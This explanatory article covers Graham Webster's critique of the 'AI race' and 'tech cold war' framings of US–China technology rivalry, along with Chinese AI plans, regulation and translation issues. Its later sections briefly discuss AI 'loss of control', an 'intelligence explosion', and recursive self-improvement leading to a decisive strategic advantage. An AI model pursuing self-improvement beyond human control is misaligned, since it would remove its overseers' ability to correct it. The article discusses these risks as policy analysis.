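# Graham Webster's critique of the "AI race" and "tech cold war" framing of US–China relations

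## Who is Graham Webster, and what framing does he dispute?

Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford University who works on Chinese technology policy and US–China relations. He is also editor-in-chief of the DigiChina Project, which translates and explains Chinese policy documents in English. Since 2018 he has objected to two common descriptions of US–China relations in technology. One is the "tech cold war", a lasting struggle between two rival blocs on the model of the US–Soviet Cold War. The other is the "AI race", a single contest in artificial intelligence (AI) that one country will win and the other will lose. American officials of both parties and technology executives use such terms, usually to support a policy. Webster accepts that the two countries compete, but he doubts that either phrase makes clear what they are competing over.

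### From Track II talks to DigiChina

Webster worked in Beijing as a journalist, writing about the Chinese internet for CNET News, before he joined Yale Law School in 2012. According to his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he was responsible for the Track II dialogues of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center until 2017. These unofficial talks, which run alongside or in place of talks between governments, brought together experts and former officials from the US and China. A longer biography at DigiChina adds that he led the center's programme on cyberspace in US–China relations during the same years. He also wrote extensively on the South China Sea, so he had dealt with the military side of the relationship well before the argument over AI.

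DigiChina began informally, among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who could read Chinese regulations and wanted to explain them to colleagues who could not. They took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank, and DigiChina published its first work in July 2017. That month, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and the group produced the first complete English translation. In June 2018 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a fund run by Harvard and MIT centres, gave the project $250,000 because, it said, international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum". Webster brought DigiChina to Stanford in 2019. By 2020 more than 40 people had contributed, and it had published more than 80 translations and analyses.

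Webster explained the premise of the work in a 2020 interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. People in Washington told him that nobody could know what China was doing on technology policy because it was all secret. He answered that the political system is often opaque, but that a great deal is public for anyone who reads Chinese. DigiChina's contributors translate laws, plans and speeches, then explain the institutions behind them and what their stock phrases mean in Chinese legal usage. This approach is limited because published plans are poor evidence about unpublished ones.

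Translation has since become a smaller part of the project's work. Webster said in August 2025 that it now issues periodic reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows. It also gathers specialists to comment on new texts. In May 2025, eight of them discussed a message about AI from Xi Jinping to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The project's readers include people who work on military rivalry, and those who disagree with Webster about the race often read the same documents. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted the translation of the 2017 plan in *In Their Own Words* and called the project "of great use to the China research community".

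### Race, arms race, cold war

Newspapers use "AI race" and "tech cold war" interchangeably, but the terms imply different things. A race, taken literally, has a finish line and a winner. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, points out that the phrase "the Space Race" made sense because there was a clear objective, landing people on the Moon. Webster's later argument against the phrase "AI race" centres on whether AI has any such finish line.

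An arms race requires two sides that each build weapons because the other is building them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the mechanism, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma: one state arms to defend itself, the other sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less secure. This can continue for decades without a winner, so showing that AI has no finish line is not enough to show that there is no arms race.

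Christensen, in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War*, lists three features of the US–Soviet cold war: an ideological struggle for the allegiance of third countries, separate economic blocs, and opposing alliance systems that fought proxy wars. He finds none of them between the United States and China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2025), a review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications and major policy documents, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article. They argue that "cold war" and "arms race", unlike "competition", turn the matter into one of national security, in which the other state is a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

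Within two months, Webster replied to the *Wired* headline, among others, in an article for MIT Technology Review, *The US and China aren't in a "cold war," so stop calling it that* (2018). He disputed the economic half of the comparison, writing that Soviet and American science had developed on largely independent tracks, whereas the United States and China share one intertwined technology sector. He gave two examples, which he later repeated in his blog post *Stop Calling It A Cold War*. A US threat to cut off American semiconductors had nearly shut down ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment and phones. Apple relied on Chinese components and assembly and earned a fifth of its revenue in China. He argued that ignoring these ties "encourages policymakers' worst instincts".

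Webster's argument rests on the interdependence of the US and Chinese technology sectors. Governments can reduce that interdependence through decoupling, which means deliberately separating the two sectors by limiting trade, investment, data, research and products. In *Symbiosis and Strife*, Danzig and Laskai trace the impulse to decouple to the interdependence itself, because ties that formed in better times have come to look like vulnerabilities. ZTE's near-collapse can be read as proof that the two economies are one system, or as a reason for China to leave it. Webster's 2018 objection weakens as decoupling proceeds, though decoupling would have to go very far before the two sectors looked like the Soviet and American ones.

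Analysts use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The standard precedents are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, supposed Soviet leads on which American officials based policy but which did not exist. One of the main criticisms in the literature, according to He and Heeks, is that Americans similarly exaggerate the threat from Chinese AI. This claim has to be judged separately from the metaphors, because people can exaggerate China's capabilities whether or not they use the word "race". Some of the evidence for it is now dated. One count that He and Heeks cite, of 61 notable American machine-learning models against 15 Chinese ones, predates the January 2025 release of R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the American leaders.

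Webster's own complaint in 2020 was milder. He called "AI arms race" and "decoupling" caricatures, and said they gave debate a useful framework but tend to "prejudge the outcomes of a huge number of developments".

### How the race story spread in Washington

Yi-Ling Liu, a technology journalist, traced the history of the race framing in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in the spring of 2026. She begins with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which American defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race.

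Companies with different needs then found the Chinese threat useful. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. By 2021 this kind of answer had the nickname "China defense", the researcher Shazeda Ahmed told The Markup. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the military, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign to tell Californians that a state bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

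After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. According to Liu, the belief took hold among them that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over every rival. In this version of the race, the prize was a single invention and second place was worth nothing, whereas the Booz Allen article had described a broad technological contest. Liu, citing *The New Yorker*, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official concluded this was a sales pitch.

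In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The administration kept the race framing but changed what counted as winning. Several of its advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race". Anthropic could now cite the race to ask for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, could cite it to ask for looser ones.

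Liu openly argues a case. Her article draws on a forthcoming paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. She also discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where she works. Her article names the same organisation as a backer of think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. Webster is one of the experts she quotes, so her article is not independent support for his view. Her evidence is strong on who used the race framing and who stood to gain from it. It is weaker on cause, since Pentagon budgets might have risen anyway, and a company that profits from a warning may still be right. Liu acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

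### Why many people mean it

Those concerns begin with the technology, because most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, and software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are. He and Heeks, who are critical of the cold war label, set out this reasoning and add that China's armed forces have been moving towards what they call "intelligentized warfare". They cite Michael Horowitz, an analyst who warned in 2018 that the United States could take its military superiority for granted and lose it, as the Royal Navy did when the aircraft carrier arrived.

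Others start from China's conduct. Manuel, Singh and Paine (2020), in *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate*, write that China systematically extracts advanced technology from the West, partly through legal means such as investment and partly through cybertheft and industrial espionage. According to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the two governments want different world orders, and AI is a means to the power that will decide which order prevails. Michael Sobolik writes of a "Cold War with Beijing" in *High-Tech Friendly Fire*, though he acknowledges that China differs from the Soviet Union and notes that it dominates markets from electric vehicles to drones.

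People who believe in a race also don't always ask for lighter regulation. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and is alarmed by the lack of control. Although Rhodium Group analysts argue in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that a real struggle over world order is under way, they acknowledge that no government has a clear vision of what "winning" looks like, which is very close to Webster's complaint.

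### What Webster shares with other critics, and his own position

Many writers now doubt that the AI race has a single finish line. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argued the point in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. He and Jim Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin describes innovation and platform races with many winners. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays against the arms-race metaphor by diplomats, economists and others. While Kahl and Graylin propose better ways to describe the race, Webster expects anyone who uses the word "race" to justify it. As a translator, he also suspects that "AGI" and its usual Chinese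 equivalent do not mean the same thing.

Webster states his position most fully in an August 2025 interview with Justin Hendrix, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. Hendrix raised a question that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had asked in Congress: what if the Einstein in every American's pocket is a Chinese one? Webster replied that Chinese chatbots' censorship of political history is a drawback, but hardly matters to someone who wants help with mathematics or code. He treated military use as a separate concern, saying that the US and Chinese armed forces are building capabilities for a possible war with each other and that a Pentagon planner is right to think about it. He said he disagrees with people who dismiss the whole subject. He told Hendrix that he keeps pushing people to "specify what it is they're concerned about and justify it".

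## How does he read China's AI plans and capabilities?

Webster relies mainly on official documents for evidence about the Chinese side when he asks what the United States and China are competing over. He asks which agency wrote a text and why, and he checks the key terms in Chinese before drawing conclusions from the English translation. Some of his interpretations have held up better over time than others.

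### The 2017 plan

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 set targets up to 2030, by when China meant to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". On 1 August the plan's four translators published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), which gave three readings under separate names. Webster wrote his with Paul Triolo, then an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group.

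Triolo and Webster wrote that the plan was "clearly driven by China's waning Ministry of Science and Technology", which wanted to stay relevant. The drafters had tied AI to almost every other state science programme and proposed a new AI Plan Promotion Office inside the ministry. They had given the leading role to a coordinating group for science and technology, which had at times competed with the group overseeing China's internet regulator. If this reading is right, some of the plan's grand language was meant to win the ministry money and standing, and foreign readers should have discounted it.

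Triolo and Webster also took seriously the drafters' admissions that China remained far behind in AI hardware, such as the graphics processors that train machine-learning systems, and that private companies were leading on commercial uses. Those companies held the data and could pay for the best people, so Triolo and Webster doubted that government scientists and planners would lead the work. They expected China to be among the leaders in several kinds of application by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". Much of that has come true early. The Chinese models that worry Washington in 2026 come from companies such as Moonshot, although one of the best known, DeepSeek, is now partly state-owned, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

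The two men were unsure what it would mean for one nation to "lead" in AI, because many applications depend on data from one language or place. A company with the best Chinese-language system in the world could not necessarily sell it in other languages, and a self-driving car needs detailed maps of the roads it drives on. A country could therefore lead in one application and trail in another. The language example is now much weaker because one large model can handle many languages, and Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have users worldwide.

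Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, called his part "Not a Moonshot". He wrote that the Moon programme had one clear objective, whereas this plan read like "a Santa's list", with little on how to achieve any of it except by spending money. Some phrases were included only to placate rival agencies. He warned against dismissing the plan, because officials use real political capital on such documents and budgets follow. He also thought it was wrong to see the plan only as a ploy for world domination. The drafters were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and military modernisation was one goal among many.

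Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, read the plan as more competitive than Triolo and Webster did. She wrote that China's leaders see AI as a core part of international competition and want to "occupy the commanding heights" of the field, perhaps surpassing the United States. She agreed with Triolo and Webster about the weakness in chips, but she also examined the plan's provisions for sharing research between civilian laboratories and the armed forces. Triolo and Webster's part left out these provisions, which alarmed American defence officials most.

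DigiChina returned to the plan in October 2019 with *AI Policy and China*, a report by 14 specialists. Its editors suggested in the introduction that even the plan's drafters might call their targets "educated guesses". Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner found in the report that Chinese experts saw "stubborn dependencies" behind the industry's market success. Karman Lucero argued that the plans, combined with political tightening, hindered AI governance. Triolo and Webster had been more hopeful in 2017, when they called the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". Chinese regulators issued a series of binding rules from 2021 onwards, so the 2017 assessment proved more accurate on this point.

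The translation had its own faults. In August 2017 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, posted corrections under fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a LessWrong forum post linking to the brief. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in the passage on supervising AI the translators wrote "security" every time instead of judging from context. In Wei Dai's version, the plan called for monitoring, early warning and certification of AI safety. The plan also named "robot alienation" as a problem for countries to study together. Wei Dai guessed that this meant robots developing alien values, while another commenter passed on a friend's guess that it meant people losing their jobs to robots. An American who read DigiChina's translation in 2017 for signs of Chinese interest in AI safety could easily have missed them.

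### The word behind "AGI"

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, causes more confusion than *anquan*. Webster told Hendrix in August 2025 that it translates back into English as "general purpose" AI. In that sense, it contrasts with specialised systems, and a chatbot that can draft a letter and debug a program arguably already qualifies. In English, AGI often implies a threshold beyond which a machine can do almost anything, which Webster calls the "Everything Machine" or the "God Machine". Translating the Chinese term as "AGI" can therefore lead Americans to read superintelligence into a plan that may promise only versatile software. Webster recommends asking what a given writer means by the term.

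People still make this mistake. A LessWrong post was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, and commenters debated whether the Chinese phrase meant "general-purpose" AI instead. Professional translators also have to choose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an essay by the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu in English as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, and its translator explained that the choice followed how Chinese writers usually use the term. A footnote in GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English renderings and leaves the choice to context.

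At least some people in China seem to want AGI in the strong sense. Webster himself said there is good evidence that the head of DeepSeek is trying to build the Everything Machine. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* challenges Webster most directly. It argues that Party sources and policy documents since 2017 show a sustained interest in AGI, and that Beijing regards it as a lever of international power. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou describe leading state-funded institutes that pursue AGI differently from the American companies, using systems that learn by acting in real surroundings.

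The Chinese industry has also changed how it talks about AGI since Webster spoke. Graylin found in July 2026 that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", a far higher bar than "general purpose", though lower than superintelligence. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) described Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Webster is still right about the word, but a company that wants its models to train themselves has much the same ambition as its American rivals.

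Military intentions are harder to read. In 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese state programme to build AGI. But he acknowledged, as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* points out, that he had no view into China's defence sector. Webster's method gives no view into it either.

### Two action plans in one week

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover, on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China's foreign ministry released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, which Webster was attending. He thought the timing was probably a coincidence, though he wondered whether China had chosen the name "action plan" to match.

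Much of the Chinese text was familiar to him. It favours the United Nations and promises help to developing countries, as Chinese diplomats have done for years, and it resembles the foreign ministry's earlier initiatives on cybersecurity and data. He gave Hendrix two explanations for the attachment to the UN. The high-minded one is that every country belongs to it; the hard-nosed one is that China has a veto there. (The veto applies only in the Security Council, so the second explanation covers less than he implied.)

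The slightly sharper focus on mechanisms, including a global platform for sharing data, seemed newer, as did the phrase "multi-stakeholder governance". China had traditionally wanted only governments to run the internet, whereas a multi-stakeholder body includes others. Webster found the rest vague and said a lot of the text was "vibes-based". It committed Beijing to nothing specific, no other government had signed it, and he could not work out how AI would be both open source and "controllable".

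He still called the difference between the two plans stark. The American one was about beating China and dominating the world, and the Chinese one was about working together. He also saw parallels, since both governments encouraged open models and industrial upgrading and courted other countries. But the comparison flatters China, because Washington was setting out a national strategy while China's foreign ministry was making an offer to other governments. The State Council's domestic AI plans would be a fairer match for the American plan, and in 2017 the State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage".

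Other analysts treat the cooperative language as a form of competition. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make that charge in their title, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. In DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries onto Chinese technology. Graylin agreed about the intent but thought the organisation's programme of training and access to computing could fit with the UN's own. David Edelman, speaking on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), disliked the race label but said China does have "a political and economic imperative" that revolves around a race. Webster had told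 Hendrix that the competitive view exists in China but is not "the centerpiece".

He also said that Chinese policy is continuous, while American policy changes direction abruptly. That is a fair description of China's diplomacy, but its domestic policy has shifted several times. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) count four eras since 2017: light regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a looser period of catching up, and since early 2025 a "Crossroads Era" that they find unusually hard to predict. In an article for The Wire China, Webster himself placed the crackdown and the later investment in AI within a long pattern of shifts.

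### Models, factories and rules since 2025

In August 2025 Webster reported a feeling in Shanghai that Chinese models were "not so far behind", and named Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's models among the strong ones. He distrusted the rankings, which are based on the assumption that all AI advances along one path. The gap has narrowed since. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a DigiChina forum, Samm Sacks of New America wrote that the release "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote there that Chinese models "are approaching the frontier", and the American lead is now a matter of months. Censorship has not held the companies back abroad, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) shows. That fits what Webster told Hendrix about users who only want help with mathematics or code.

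He also noticed that people in Chinese discussions labelled "AI" talked more about manufacturing and power grids, and less about superintelligence, than Americans would. Beijing has since written this preference into policy. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) reports that the recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan include an "AI+ Initiative" to put AI into every sector. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

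However, targets are poor evidence of use. On the Hoover Institution podcast *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded in October, the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed why China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many assume. Graylin reported that Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, still does roughly 80 percent of its own assembly by hand. Webster observed what people discuss at a conference, which can't show how much AI Chinese factories use.

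His reading of regulation was better supported, because the published texts have legal force. He traced China's system to "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. More specific rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI build on these. Companies may not use customers' personal data to charge some of them more. They must label AI-generated content conspicuously, and platforms must keep the label attached as a post circulates. The same rules enforce political censorship. Webster told Hendrix that there was much to disagree with in this system, but that it was coherent and already in operation, while the US government was trying to deregulate.

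China drafts and enforces its AI rules less rigidly than the texts suggest. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report, says that a 2023 draft would have required all training data to satisfy the censors. The final version applied the controls only to output shown to the general public. Webster told the reporters that regulators want the state to guide how AI transforms society, but must consider whether enforcement "could undermine entrepreneurship and business vitality". Chorzempa also describes behind-the-scenes supervision of the labs, which leaves no public text.

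By late 2026 China had more AI rules but still no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* covers a new statutory article that requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets no detailed duties for companies. The legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. In December 2025 the government proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require companies to step in when a user seems likely to come to harm.

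### Losing control of AI

Webster told Hendrix that Chinese regulation largely did not address future, more powerful systems. He said that nothing in it was "seriously contemplating existential risk" from a language model that turns into a superintelligence. He was agnostic about whether that danger is real.

In January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials that new technology must not "spiral out of control". At the Shanghai conference in July he warned of "loss of control" (失控) over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in the DigiChina forum that this was his first known remark of the kind, but she was not convinced that he used the term as Western safety researchers do. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

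The signals in September were mixed. A columnist in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) described Beijing rebuffing Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering", while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. That month China also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, credited it with naming loss of control as a risk, in an interview that 张 (2026) published as *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*

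In mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI might pursue aims contrary to human expectations and threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that no publication this authoritative had written about existential risk in stronger terms, as jacquesthibs reports. The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Its central term, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". Webster's advice about AGI applies here too, to people who want to find agreement between the two countries.

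His 2025 remark is out of date on official thinking but more accurate on binding rules. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models, and Graylin found that regulators cared mainly about information security and that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". Triolo, Webster's co-author in 2017, was more impressed after the same conference. He described a growing network of Chinese institutions able to test advanced models, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable. But he saw little public evidence that the laboratory has any legal power to inspect a company's model before release.

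## Why does he say the "AI race" is not one specific contest?

In a Substack post in the spring of 2026, Webster went from asking people to specify their concerns to arguing against the word "race" itself. Aventine's *We Might be Getting the US-China AI Race All Wrong* (2026), a newsletter round-up of 28 May, summarises and quotes the post without giving its title or date. According to Aventine, he argued that AI is a sprawling set of technologies, so it is unclear where within it anyone is racing, and that the supposed race has no well-defined finish line.

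Webster argued that even a race to AGI "simply is not a specific thing" until people agree on a definition. He wrote that the concept "has always been speculative and diffuse". Machines have clearly achieved some versions of it, in his view, while others are so far beyond today's systems that he could hardly see a path to them.

Writers disagree about what AGI is and whether it already exists. *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) declared in January that AGI had already arrived. If so, a race to build it was over before Webster wrote about it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives the simplest definition, a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence, but "intelligence" is itself hard to define. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told the magazine that AI researchers are often overconfident about how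 to measure it.

However, speakers can replace a vague word with a precise one. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* accepts that there is no single "human level", since people differ and intelligence has many dimensions, but still treats levels and thresholds of capability as crucial to discuss. Someone who says "the first country to automate AI research completely" has met Webster's demand. His conclusion therefore applies only when people don't say what they mean by the race, and politicians often don't. In September 2026, for example, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that whoever wins the AI race wins.

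### Contests without a finish line

The lack of a finish line shows only that "race" is a poor metaphor. A rivalry can be real without one, as when two companies compete for the same customers for fifty years. To conclude anything more, Webster needs his other premise, that nobody has said where the contest is.

Martin Chorzempa has since offered an answer, outlining three races on the Hoover Institution podcast recorded in October 2026. The first is for frontier capabilities, or who has the most capable models. The second is for domestic diffusion, or how widely a country's own businesses and public services use AI. The third is for international diffusion, or whose AI the rest of the world adopts.

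Webster can't object that the three contests are meaningless, because each can be measured in some way and none needs a finish line. But they don't add up to one race. A country might lead in one and trail in another, and a move that helps in one can hurt in another. For example, an American company that keeps its best model closed makes the model harder for Chinese rivals to copy, but gives up foreign users who want one they can download and run themselves. Anyone who says that America must "win" still has to say which contest matters most, and why.

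Webster also doesn't distinguish between how people behave and what they stand to gain. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that the companies are going fast, say they are racing and fear that others will get there first. She doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even if they care only about themselves. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper co-written by Leonard Dung, disputes that powerful nations serve their own interests by speeding up to build AGI before their competitors. It argues that people who hold this view underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. On this account, people are behaving as if they are in a race, and the disagreement is about whether they should.

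### One path or several

Webster also distrusts model rankings because they assume a single path for AI, an assumption he called "insane" when he spoke to Hendrix in August 2025. Several people in Shanghai had told him that they expected American models to run into dangers first, like canaries in a coal mine, because they were further ahead. That expectation makes sense only if Chinese models are following the same route. American politicians reason in a similar way when they fear falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall Senator Chuck Schumer telling the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into orbit.

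There is good evidence that the Chinese and American AI industries are investing differently. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) describes Chinese developers as racing for efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. Zilan Qian, whose post Aventine also summarises, contrasts Silicon Valley's faith in AI that improves itself by writing better code with a Chinese view that models need contact with the real world to become more useful.

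Webster thought this could work in China's favour. Chinese companies cannot buy the most expensive chips or match American spending on giant computing clusters, so they invest in other things. He told Hendrix that if sheer scale does not produce an "ultimate victory", the Chinese investments may prove more productive on average.

The evidence on the models themselves fits Webster's argument less well. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it spent more computation working through a problem before answering, and o1 showed that this worked at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew which approach to pursue, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this example to show how quickly knowledge leaks.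 It also shows an American and a Chinese laboratory pursuing the same approach a few months apart.

The generality of these models is also a problem for Webster's first premise. AI may be many technologies, but one model can now translate, write code and do mathematics, so a lead in general models carries over into many uses. It does not carry over into all of them, because some need more than a model. A factory robot, for example, also needs motors, sensors and someone to install it.

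### The Einstein in the pocket

Eric Schmidt's question about the Chinese Einstein came up at a House committee hearing in April 2025, where Cliff Bentz, a Republican from Oregon, was asking witnesses how to explain the AI race to the American people. Schmidt expected every citizen to have an Einstein on their phone within five to ten years. Webster critiqued the question for Hendrix.

He first doubted the forecast, questioning whether computation could amount to Einstein's kind of intelligence and whether a phone could have enough power to run it. The second doubt is weak, because a phone only needs a connection to a data centre. But he set both aside and supposed, for the sake of argument, that highly capable "text extrusion machines" would come, some of them made in China.

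Webster first examined the concern about censorship. The apps for DeepSeek and for Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, are designed to avoid politically sensitive parts of Chinese history. He said this matters because a government that controls discourse has "its thumb on the scale" of the information system. But the underlying model may not have the app's restrictions, and the American company Perplexity had tried to remove them from DeepSeek's models. Webster considered it an open question whether censorship lasts once outsiders can modify a model.

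Webster thought there was something xenophobic in caring whether a model was Chinese when its users only wanted help with mathematics or "vibe coding" (having a chatbot write software from plain-language instructions). He would rather people stopped believing what chatbots tell them, wherever the chatbots come from.

His indifference is convincing for mathematics, where the user can check the answer, but less so for code. People who run software they can't read are trusting whoever trained the model not to have planted a weakness in it, and a government might have reasons to ask for one. The same concern applies to American models, but an American official will reasonably worry more about Chinese ones.

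Webster called military use the "bigger issue" and thought Schmidt had stronger arguments there, though he did not accept them. Schmidt is among those who fear that a sudden leap in AI would greatly improve weapons, spying and cyberattacks, along with the defences against them. Webster accepted that armed forces would make good use of the technology if such a leap happened. Since the US and Chinese militaries are preparing for a possible war with each other, he thought a Pentagon planner would naturally want the leap to happen at home rather than in an adversary's country, and he called that concern "totally reasonable".

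Webster concedes a good deal here. If it matters where a breakthrough happens, then there is something worth reaching first, and a planner can reasonably call the effort to reach it a race. Webster's remaining disagreement with Schmidt is about how likely the breakthrough is and what would follow from it. He called the "magical moment" a "big bet", but he also acknowledged that policymakers "have to make bets". Doing nothing is itself a bet that the moment won't come, and a small chance of a very large loss can justify a lot of preparation.

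### Could a short lead become permanent?

People who think the bet is a good one believe in a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting dominance that worried Biden's officials. In a 2024 report, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence before China. He predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. A commission that advises Congress on China adopted similar reasoning within months, according to 观察者网's *不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese report on an article in The Guardian.

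The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good enough at AI research helps build a better one, which does the research faster, and so on. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead, and any laboratory's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level. In the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival's pace then doubles too, so it remains six months behind, but six months now represents twice as much progress. Each further doubling widens the gap in ability while the gap in time stays the same.

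Self-improvement alone does not make a lead permanent if the rival can follow the same path. The leader would have to use its lead, while it lasted, to do something the rival could not reverse. Arbel and Tokson say this would mean conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They say policymakers who want this should admit it instead of talking about "winning". They also doubt that the improvement would compound for long, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would run short.

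Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* offers another argument against the idea of an AI race. If an AI went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight, its makers would have no chance to correct it between versions, and the post's author knows nobody who expects such a fast takeoff and isn't also a "doomer". The post argues that people who reject that scenario should think of AI as they think of electricity or stealth bombers, which might tip the balance of "a badly timed war" but which other countries soon copy. This argument leaves out intermediate speeds. A takeoff lasting a year or two might leave time to keep the system under control and still give the leader a dangerous advantage.

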